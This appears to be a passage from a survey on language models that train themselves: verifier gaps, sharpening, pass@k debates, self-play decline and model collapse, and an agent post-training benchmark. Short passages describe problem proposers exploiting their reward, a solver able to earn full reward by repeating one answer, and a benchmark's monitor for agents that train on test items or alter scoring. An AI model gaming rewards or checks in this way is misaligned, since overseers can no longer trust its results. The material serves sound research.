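The last term is the information that the signal adds to what the weights already contain. A yes-or-no verdict on one attempt adds at most 1 bit, or at most 0.72 bits if the model solves the problem 20% of the time. A document can contain thousands of bits, which helps explain why loops that need new facts usually search for them.

The signal also has to stay independent of the model. If the verifier changes along with the model it grades, it is no longer an outside signal, and the original limit applies again. A verifier's random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, while systematic ones accumulate.

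In programming and mathematics, a verifier may supply computation rather than facts. Running a program reliably produces results that the model would often get wrong, though it adds no facts about subjects such as elections or chemistry.

### The generation–verification gap

Loops without an outside verifier usually depend on the model being better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, named this difference the generation–verification gap and measured it as the accuracy of the answers a verifier keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a share $p$ of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts a share $a$ of the right ones and $b$ of the wrong ones, the accuracy of the kept answers is

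$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If a model makes 1,000 attempts and 200 are right, a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones keeps 190 right answers and 80 wrong ones. About 70% of the kept answers are right, compared with 20% of all attempts, so training on them can improve the model even though the verifier makes mistakes. If 1% of the attempts were right, only about 9% of the answers it kept would be right. A verifier that accepted right and wrong answers equally often would not increase the share of right answers.

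Song, Zhang and colleagues had base models answer each question 128 times and judge their own answers. Very small models generally couldn't improve their maths this way, because their judgements were no better than chance. With some ways of asking for a judgement, the gap, measured as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with the computation used in pre-training. Trivia and 4-by-4 Sudoku gave very different results:

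| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion weights | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion weights | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

A finished Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest model tested could check one well enough to benefit. Recognising the right answer to a trivia question seems to take much the same knowledge as producing it.

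Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that the result for trivia doesn't always hold. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, each stated in ten ways. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, so self-checking might help with facts a model has half learned. But a model that almost never produces the right answer gives its verifier few correct answers to accept. When the training data covered a fact too little, the models learned neither to recognise the right answer nor to produce it.

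Song and colleagues found that for a given verifier, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers got stronger, because its mistakes were harder to spot. When models trained repeatedly on answers they had checked themselves, the gap nearly vanished within two or three rounds.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, gave a mathematical account of how a model could improve without outside feedback. They call the process sharpening. The model scores its own answers, and training makes it more likely to give the ones that score highest. In the simplest version, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer:

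$$r(y \mid x) = \log P(y \mid x)$$

Calculating the probability of a given answer $y$ to a question $x$ is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be very hard. Suppose a model begins its answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it chooses evenly between two endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 30%. After "B" it always ends the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Picking the most probable token at each step leads to an "A" answer and misses the most probable answer overall. Long answers have far too many possible combinations of tokens to check them all.

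A model can learn from its own output by sampling many answers and training on the one with the highest score. In tests of seven models on six tasks, the best of 50 samples was often more accurate than the answer the model gave by choosing the most probable token at each step. After fine-tuning on such answers, the model could produce similar ones in a single attempt. The new weights store the results of a search that the old model could also have done, but only with much more computation.

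Sharpening works only if the model already produces a good answer sometimes. An answer with a probability of 0.1% takes about 1,000 attempts on average to appear. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can relax this requirement. Sharpening must also score correct answers higher than wrong ones, which it won't do when the model is confidently wrong. The majority vote used in some self-play systems has the same weakness, although *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that the vote was more accurate than single attempts on three of its test sets.

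### Learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a self-play loop keeps improving a model only if each round's data contain more that the model is able to learn. To make this precise, they use the measure that Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity. It starts from the predictor that describes the data $D$ most compactly:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{C,T}} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(D)}\right] \right\}$$

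$\mathcal{P}_{C,T}$ is the set of predictors that fit within a capacity $C$ and a computing time $T$, and $|P|$ is a predictor's length in bits. The second term is the part of the data that the predictor can't predict. The learnable information is $|P^*|$, the length of the best predictor. The best predictor is very short for a million zeros, and also for a million random digits, because a longer one wouldn't help. It is long for data with a complicated but discoverable pattern. A larger model may find such a pattern in data that look random to a smaller one, so the measure depends on the learner as well as the data.

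The paper sets three conditions for lasting improvement:

- **Asymmetry between roles.** Proposing and checking a problem should be easier than solving it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for instance, while recovering them from their product is hard. As the solver improves, the proposer and verifier have to improve too, or the problems become too easy.
- **Growing capacity.** The model needs more weights, or more time to reason, as the data become more complex.
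- **Outside information.** The loop should keep finding new material suited to the model's current ability. A fixed collection of documents eventually runs out of things to teach.

The evidence for these conditions is limited. In a set-up based on Absolute Zero, stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable information, and problems that required finding a program contained more than those that required finding its input or output. As solvers got larger, they extracted more information from the data up to a point and then less, possibly because the largest ones memorised it. During self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated instead of rising. The measure therefore responds to changes in the loop, but no experiment tested whether a loop that met all three conditions would keep improving. Liu, Qi and colleagues also note that a model can learn a great deal from data without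 getting better at the task.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier, often abbreviated RLVR, using pass@k averaged over many problems, with $k$ as high as the hundreds:

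$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - (1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to zero. Pass@1, the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt, rises from 16% to 40%. Pass@256, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

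Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation, by contrast, could add reasoning patterns that the student had lacked.

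With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and found that the trained models stayed ahead of the base models at every number of attempts. Guessing can't explain all of the original result, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where solutions have to pass tests.

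Other critics argue that the training runs were too short or too narrow. The developers of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time across several subjects, reported that such training extends what a model can solve. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes a related view, that reinforcement learning adds most in subjects where the base model had little training. But its own results mostly show models keeping the range of solutions they already had.

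### Newer tests of pass@k

Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that much of the published evidence was weaker than it looked. Yang retested nine public models at ordinary limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover (an early lead followed by a later deficit), and that result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The length limit alone could change the result, because base models write longer answers and reach the limit more often. On the same 1,000 problems, one model showed no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens and a clear one with 32,000.

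With the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5-billion-weight models fell behind their base model, but the results did not support a loss for two 7-billion-weight models. ProRL, one of the models that fell behind, scored 11.4 points above its base model with one attempt per problem and 2.1 points below it with 128 attempts. This result counts against the claim for longer training, at least in competition maths.

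A small group of problems accounted for the loss. ProRL never solved 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once in 128 attempts. It solved about 11 that the base model hadn't, though some of these differences could be luck. On average, training helped with hard problems, but its effects varied greatly. For example, the base model solved each of two problems 14 times in 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the problems it no longer solved, ProRL usually repeated the same wrong answer.

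Yang also trained several copies of one 1.5-billion-weight model and tested each with up to 4,096 attempts per problem on 3,000 problems. Four copies trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the original model after about 200 attempts. By the end, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the original, a difference small enough to be chance. A copy fine-tuned on reference solutions, which brought in outside information, solved 24 more problems than the original, although its gain at one attempt was only about half that of the reinforcement-learning copies.

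Other recent results are mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports that another 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 rose from 37.7% to 54.6% while its pass@64 stayed at 77.4%, even though its solutions became less varied. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes such conflicting findings to a "primacy bias" that arises during training.

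Whether a gain counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the original model gets. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 2.5% chance of solving it in 256. Training that made the model solve the problem reliably would therefore look like a new ability if the original model were tested with 256 attempts, but like sharpening if it were given a million. These experiments also used open models with at most 32 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about larger models with much longer training.

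### Trade-offs and combined skills

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Yinuo Liu (2026) claims to settle the dispute with a theorem. In Liu's model, a language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies, and reinforcement learning shifts probability towards those that succeed most often. Suppose algebra solves six problems out of ten and geometry solves the other four. Shifting from an even split to 80% algebra raises pass@1 from 50% to 56%, but lowers the success rate on the geometry problems from 50% to 20%. If each strategy solves at least one problem that no other strategy can, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem.

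The theorem is correct given its assumptions, but they are restrictive. It assumes that the model uses the same mix of strategies for every problem, whereas a real model can learn to use geometry on geometry problems, which would raise pass@1 to 100% in this example. It also assumes that the set of strategies is fixed, which excludes new ones by assumption.

Experiments on combining skills suggest that reinforcement learning can produce new strategies. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained a model to solve puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. The model could then solve puzzles with more numbers, using arrangements of operations that hadn't appeared in training. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to test whether a model could combine facts stored in its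 weights with facts in its prompt. Reinforcement learning taught it to do so only if it had first learned each skill separately through fine-tuning.

A new combination still has to succeed at least once before a verifier can reward it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can help a model solve problems that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves unsolved.

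## What happens when the loop runs for many rounds?

A model that keeps training on its own problems and answers usually improves for a few rounds, levels off and then gets worse. Wang and colleagues ran a self-play loop for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. They tested it along the way on 500 held-out problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight attempts at each:

| Round | Accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts | Different correct methods per problem |
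|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy peaked in round 4. Wang and colleagues say it declined from round 9, although their figures show it had already dropped nearly 5 points by round 8. The model became less reliable and also solved a smaller range of problems, whereas in some reinforcement learning experiments a model became more reliable as its range narrowed.

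The paper is inconsistent about which loop this was. It first calls it R-Zero, but later sections describe a simpler loop that checked answers against the true ones instead of a majority vote. R-Zero itself peaked in round 9. If the later description is correct, wrong labels can't explain the decline. The scores are also oddly low, since the paper's main results give the untrained model 68% on MATH. The rise and fall is therefore more trustworthy than the exact scores.

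### Learnable information gain

Wang and colleagues wanted a warning that would come before accuracy fell. The variance of the rewards, the entropy of the model's outputs and two measures of variety in wording all fluctuated without giving one. Their alternative, learnable information gain, measures how much of a round's data a model fitted to the previous round fails to predict:

1. A training program fine-tunes a fresh copy of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on the previous round's questions and answers.
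2. The small model computes its average loss per token on that round's data and on the new round's data.
3. The gain is the second figure minus the first.

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}_{t-1}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}_{t-1}(D_{t-1})$$

Here $D_t$ is the data from round $t$, and $\bar{\ell}_{t-1}$ is the average loss of the small model fitted to round $t-1$. If that model fits its data perfectly, the gain splits into two parts:

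$$C_t = \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + \left[H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})\right]$$

$p_t$ is the probability distribution of the texts in round $t$. The first part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from predicting the new data with the old distribution instead of its own. It is zero only if the two distributions match. The second part is the change in entropy.

The two parts can cancel. Suppose a round contains equal numbers of algebra and geometry problems, and the next contains 90% algebra and 10% geometry. Counting only the type of problem, the divergence is

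$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a change of −0.53, so the gain is zero even though the data has changed a great deal. A model that assigns equal probability to both types has the same loss on each, so its loss is the same for any mix. The opposite shift, from a 90/10 split to equal numbers, would give a gain of 1.27 bits.

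Zero gain can therefore mean that the data has stopped changing or that it has become narrower. The difference may not matter for deciding when to stop, since both are reasons to stop. Noise is a bigger problem, because a round of garbled questions would be hard to predict and so would produce a large gain. Epiplexity, the measure from Finzi and colleagues, instead leaves out whatever a learner can't find a pattern in.

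### Stopping before the decline

In the 15-round run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues built this signal into a system called ATRI, which ends training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. Within each round, ATRI gives weight only to questions and answers that are harder for the small model to predict than the previous round's average.

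On seven maths tests, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.6% before training, 48.9% with R-Zero and 53.6% with ATRI. Removing the stopping rule lowered ATRI's score by 2.3 points, and removing the weighting lowered it by 1.1. The small model added only about 2% to the computation.

The researchers also applied the stopping rule to 15-round runs of existing methods. These included SPIN, which trains a model on its own outputs, and the system that Li, He and colleagues (2026) introduced in *R-Diverse*, a version of R-Zero with stronger penalties for repetition. These are the accuracies on MATH:

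| Method | Best round | Accuracy in that round | Accuracy in round 15 | Accuracy where the rule stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 4 | 43.0% | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| STaR | 9 | 45.4% | 36.4% | 44.9% |
| SPIN | 7 | 47.6% | 37.4% | 46.6% |
| Absolute Zero | 9 | 48.3% | 41.6% | 47.2% |
| R-Zero | 9 | 48.7% | 44.3% | 47.9% |
| R-Diverse | 8 | 49.9% | 45.5% | 48.4% |

Every method declined, even Absolute Zero, which gets its answers by running code. The rule raised average accuracy from 39.0% in round 15 to 46.3%. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems stopped rising did slightly better, at 47.0%, so the rule is mainly useful when a developer has no held-out problems. In a run that switched from maths to programming, the rule's warning came two rounds after the peak unless the researchers refitted the small model to the new subject.

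### Faulty questions and wrong labels

*Questioning the Questions* traces much of R-Zero's decline to the questions it generates. Over ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on seven maths tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% in round 3, then fell to 34.6%. This decline was much earlier and steeper than the one Wang and colleagues measured for R-Zero, so the timing depends on details of the set-up.

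GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, judged 200 of the proposer's questions from each round. In round 1, 76.5% were valid. By round 5, only 39.5% were, and the rest had missing conditions, contradictory assumptions or other faults. R-Zero's filter made this worse because it keeps questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and faulty questions often cause such disagreement. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed the filter in round 5 were valid.

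To test whether the faults did any harm, the researchers trained one copy of the base model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them faulty, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the faulty ones. The first copy scored 46.5%, barely above the base model, and the second scored 49.9%. GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model, may also have improved the questions in other ways, but its instructions were to keep their subject and difficulty close to the original.

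The pseudo-labels also got worse. In round ten, R-Zero's majority answer was correct for only 2% of valid questions, which left the loop almost no correct labels to learn from. The figure is this low partly because the solver no longer answered properly, and missing answers were counted as wrong.

Majority voting can also fail when every question is valid, because a solver rewarded for matching its own most common answer could earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Wang and colleagues list *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* among the studies in which early gains stalled or reversed during longer training.

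### Proposers that exploit their reward

Training strengthens whatever earns a proposer a high reward, whether or not it helps the solver. In R-Zero, an ambiguous question can earn the full reward.

The penalty for repetition has a similar loophole, because it groups questions by shared wording. GPT-5.6-Sol sorted 200 filtered questions from round 5 by the mathematical task they set. The three most common types made up 59.5% of the sample, but R-Zero's method had split the largest type into 22 groups. If one type filled a quarter of a batch, each of its questions would lose 0.25 from its reward if the method treated the type as a single group, but only about 0.01 if it split the type evenly into 22.

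Wang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that implicate the proposer. Bailey and colleagues, in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, attribute the plateau in long runs to a problem generator that exploits its reward. Pu and colleagues, in *Survive or Collapse*, found that the rule for admitting problems to training affects stability more than the design of the reward does. This second result fits the evidence from R-Zero, where the share of faulty questions was higher after filtering than before.

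### Old problems in new words

Li and colleagues found that R-Zero increasingly recycled problems with only the surface details changed. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can need the same equations as one about cars and wheels. GPT-4o compared new questions with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds, and the share it judged equivalent to at least one of them rose from 71% to 84%. Over the same period, R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell, as if the questions were becoming more varied.

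R-Diverse compares questions by the method needed to solve them, not by their wording. A programming model translates each question into a short program that would solve it, replacing names such as "apples" with variables. An embedding model then turns the program into a vector. The proposer loses reward if this vector is close to that of any question from earlier rounds, or close on average to all of them. Questions from earlier rounds also make up 30% of the solver's training data.

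Over five rounds, R-Diverse raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 52.6% on the seven maths tests. R-Zero peaked at 49.1% in round 3 and fell to 42.9% by round 5. Without its memory of earlier rounds, R-Diverse reached only 49.6%. The full version of R-Diverse reduced repetition, but GPT-4o still judged 53% of the final round's questions equivalent to earlier ones.

Other researchers report less favourable results for R-Diverse. *Questioning the Questions* found that it beat R-Zero by only 0.7 points in a five-round comparison. In 15-round runs by Wang and colleagues, it did better than R-Zero in every reported comparison but lost over 4 points after peaking in round 8. Its penalties seem to have delayed the decline without preventing it.

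### Narrowing topics

Questions can also crowd into a few areas of mathematics. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, measured this by dividing about 12,500 MATH problems into 128 groups of similar problems and assigning each new question to the nearest group:

| Who wrote the questions | Groups with at least one question | Share of questions in the ten largest groups |
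|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero's proposer | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism's proposer | 107 | 42.4% |

One group contained 951 of R-Zero's questions, nearly 50 times the average group size. Almost all of them asked for the smallest number that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

Prism, Mishra's alternative, rewards the proposer for neglected topics. For a question $q$ in group $c$, the reward is

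$$r(q) = g(p)\left(1 + 5e^{-n_c/\bar{n}}\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of the solver's answers that agree, $n_c$ is a running count of questions in the group, and $\bar{n}$ is the average count across all groups. The function $g$ is highest when 75% of the answers agree and zero below 50% or above 90%. For two equally difficult questions, one from an unused group earns 6 times $g$ and one from an average group about 2.8 times. In a heavily used group the bonus almost disappears. The counts carry over between rounds, so the proposer can't collect the same bonus again by returning to a topic it has just exhausted.

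After four rounds, the solver scored 81.0% on a 500-problem version of MATH, compared with 79.6% for R-Zero, a difference of seven problems. When Mishra changed the 5 that sets the size of the bonus to 1 or 8, the score fell below R-Zero's. Mishra describes rerunning R-Zero under matched conditions, but five of the seven R-Zero scores match those in *R-Diverse* to two decimal places, so they may come from earlier published results. The evidence that R-Zero's topics narrow is stronger than the evidence that Prism's wider range of topics makes a better solver.

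*Questioning the Questions* also reports that the five most common types of problem rose from 17% of R-Zero's training questions in round 1 to 69% in round 5, which is further evidence that the questions became less varied.

### Which remedies last?

Most tests of remedies run for only a few rounds. The table compares four remedies on Qwen3-4B-Base, using the average over the same seven maths benchmarks and the best score each paper reports for R-Zero. OCNR rewards questions that look new according to the solver's internal vectors.

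| Remedy | Rounds | Score with remedy | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for neglected topics (Prism) | 4 | 52.5% | 49.9% |
| Novelty reward (OCNR) | 5 | 49.6% | 49.1% |
| Penalty for repeating earlier methods (R-Diverse) | 5 | 52.6% | 49.1% |
| Checks on validity and novelty (R-Quest) | 10 | 51.9% | 49.1% |

R-Quest, the system in *Questioning the Questions*, first teaches the solver to reply "INVALID" to faulty questions, using examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled. During the loop, the solver judges each new question nine times, and the question fails if most of the replies reject it. A frozen copy of the base model then compares the question with eight others from the same batch, chosen at random, and rejects it if any sets the same kind of task. If a share $s$ of the batch sets that task, the chance of passing is about

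$$(1-s)^8$$

A task has a 43% chance of being kept when it makes up 10% of the batch and a 6% chance when it makes up 30%. Common tasks therefore become rare without disappearing, which seems useful. Doubling the number of comparisons reduced repetition further but lowered the maths scores, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of familiar problems.

R-Quest scored higher in each of its ten rounds than R-Zero did at its best. At least 94.5% of its questions were valid from round 4 onwards, and its majority answers to valid questions were still right 55% of the time in round 10. Accuracy collapsed in the later rounds when the validity check was removed, but declined more gradually and stayed above the untrained model's score when only the novelty check was removed.

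After the first five rounds, R-Quest mostly kept its gains instead of adding to them. Its best score was 51.6% in those rounds and 51.9% in the next five. It also relied on outside information, since GPT-5.6-Sol labelled a tenth of the solver's data in every round.

Human examples help too. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* tested its system, R-Few, with 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. That is about 2,300 or 11,600 examples. These are average scores on nine tests of maths and general reasoning:

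| Training | 4-billion-weight model | 8-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few with 5% of the human data | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| SPICE, which writes questions from documents | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| General-Reasoner, trained on all the human data | 54.3% | 56.0% |

With 5% of the data, R-Few scored slightly above General-Reasoner on the larger model but well below it on the smaller one. The SPICE scores come from the SPICE paper, so small differences between SPICE and R-Few don't mean much. Final scores also can't show whether human examples or documents would prevent a decline over ten or fifteen rounds.

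Wang and colleagues added outside problems after the information gain had run out. They fitted one small model to the solver's correct answers and another to its wrong ones, then chose problems that looked more like the wrong answers. The solver still wrote the solutions itself. Adding these problems raised ATRI's average maths score from 53.6% to 55.7%, which suggests that a loop can run out of useful problems before the model reaches its limit.

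### Model collapse

The narrowing of self-play resembles model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow repeated training on model-generated data. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) made the problem widely known. In its set-up, each model trains on text from the model before it. Rare content disappears first, and performance eventually falls.

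Chance alone can start this process. If a turn of phrase appears in 1% of documents, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 documents won't contain it, and a new model trained only on that sample can't learn it. Common ways of generating text speed up the loss because they favour probable words. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that learns only the spread of a set of numbers. If each generation preserves 90% of the spread, only 35% remains after ten generations.

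### Replacing real data or adding to it

Whether a model collapses depends heavily on what happens to the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, which prevented collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which each model trains on the real data and only the latest synthetic data. This can also be stable if the synthetic share is small.

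A simple case shows why keeping the data helps. Suppose a model has to learn a single number, such as an average height. It starts with a batch of real measurements, and in each round it generates another batch of the same size. Let $v$ be the expected squared error from estimating the average with one batch. If each round uses only the newest batch, every batch adds its own error to those before it, so after $t$ rounds the expected squared error is

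$$(t+1)\,v$$

If each round uses all the batches so far, the newest one counts for only $1/(t+1)$ of the total. The expected squared error is then

$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right) < 1.65\,v$$

After ten rounds, replacement gives an error of $11v$ and accumulation gives $1.56v$. The error under accumulation never exceeds $1.65v$, even though the real batch becomes a tiny share of the data.

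*Collapse or Thrive* (2025) confirmed this pattern in several kinds of model. Models trained only on synthetic data collapsed, while those trained on all the accumulated data remained stable even as the share of real data approached zero. When each generation trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, performance worsened slowly. This last case may be the most realistic, since no developer can keep training on an ever-growing collection.

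*ForTIFAI* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) tested a harsher mixture. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote the entire dataset, and the researchers added the same amount of new human text each time. The share of human text therefore fell from 100% to a sixth, and older human text survived only in rewritten form. The main experiments used small Llama and Gemma models.

The remedy in *ForTIFAI* changes the loss so that training ignores any token to which the model already gives a high probability, for example above 0.9:

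$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p \le 0.9 \\ 0 & \text{if } p > 0.9 \end{cases}$$

Models tend to be most confident about text they wrote themselves, so this removes much of the synthetic text's influence without anyone having to identify which text is synthetic. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues report that models could train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. The threshold needs tuning. In the example with the spread of numbers, a threshold of 0.85 slowed the collapse, but one of 0.80 could make the spread grow without limit.

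Researchers still disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. *ForTIFAI* cites work in which as little as 1% synthetic data caused collapse, but King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) describes research suggesting that a single outside data point could prevent it. ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, describes what seems to be the same result and notes that it comes from a specific set of models unlike realistic neural networks. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as collapse, because a model can keep some variety and still get worse.

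### Growing overconfidence

A model can also change in ways that its overall accuracy doesn't show. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own unchecked answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the model became more confident overall, and its accuracy on the 20% of questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

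In principle, training on one's own output should not have this effect. If a model with weights $\theta$ writes answer $y$ with probability $P_\theta(y)$, the average gradient from training once on its answers is

$$\sum_y P_\theta(y)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(y) = \nabla \sum_y P_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so on average the updates cancel. Sumit and colleagues found two features of their loop that upset this balance. It trained on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that particular answer. It also sampled only from the most probable tokens, so unlikely answers appeared less often than they should have. Removing each feature slowed the loss of entropy in the model's answers:

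| Loop | Entropy kept from one round to the next |
|---|---|
| Standard | 79.5% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 85.6% |
| Training once on each answer | 94.4% |
| Both changes | 100.3% |

The researchers ran the combined version only once, but the result matches the calculation. It may also be relevant to *ForTIFAI*, where the models trained on each stage's data up to ten times. Repetition could have contributed to the collapse there, along with the synthetic text itself.

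Filtering doesn't always help. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that errors grow exponentially without enough real data, but that a model can prevent collapse by using its own confidence to filter its outputs. In a single test with a simpler filter than the one in the theory, Sumit and colleagues found that keeping the more confident half of each round's answers made the model more overconfident than keeping a random half. An outside verifier is safer, but they cite *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi and colleagues, 2025), in which the gains from a verifier eventually levelled off or reversed unless the verifier was perfectly reliable.

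## Can an AI agent run the whole process alone?

An AI agent can already find data, write training code and improve a small model without human help, as long as people specify the test the model must do well on. In one result from November 2026, a team of agents closed 72% of the gap between base models and the finished versions their developers released. Agents are good at repairing a training plan but rarely replace one that has stopped working.

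### PostTrainBench

In most of the acquisition loops described so far, people decided when the model would search, how a program would filter the results and which training method to use. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) leaves these decisions to an agent. The agent gets a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, the name of a test, web access, one H100 processor and ten hours, but no training data, starter code or suggested settings. At the end it submits a trained model, which the researchers score.

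Four base models and seven tests make 28 combinations. The tests cover competition maths (AIME 2025), school maths (GSM8K), science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), calling software functions (BFCL), creative writing and health advice. The agent may not train on the test questions, change the scoring software or submit a different model. Another language model checks for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the untrained model's score.

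The overall score is a weighted average. For each test $i$, let $g_i$ be the gap between the base models' average score and that of the official instruction-tuned versions, which the developers trained themselves. The weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1/g_i}{\sum_j 1/g_j}$$

A point on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL, where the gap is three times as wide. The weighting also makes the overall score $S$ easy to interpret, because the gaps cancel:

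$$\frac{S - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{official}} - S_{\text{base}}} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} \frac{s_i - s_{i,\text{base}}}{g_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's score on test $i$. The left side is the share of the overall gap that the agent closes, and it equals the average of the shares it closes on the seven tests.

### One run, step by step

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions from descriptions.

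1. The agent wrote a to-do list, checked the time and tested the base model on 20 problems. The model solved none of them.
2. It searched the web for Magicoder's OSS-Instruct, a public collection of machine-written programming exercises. It then wrote a fine-tuning script with a filter to keep out test problems, which rejected any example that defined one of more than 70 listed functions.
3. It began two passes through 203,178 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, training was 38% complete and needed another nine hours, and the command timed out.
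4. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and one pass. This time training finished.
5. The trained model wouldn't load because a configuration file was missing. The agent downloaded the file from the original model's page, and the trained model scored 28.7% on 150 problems.
6. The agent trained on 30,000 examples for two passes, reached 37.3% on 150 problems and submitted the result.

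The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for Opus 4.5, plus up to about $30 for the processor. The agent recovered well from both failures, but the first was avoidable. Timing the training for a few minutes would have shown that it would take nearly 15 hours, and the mistake used up more than half of the budget.

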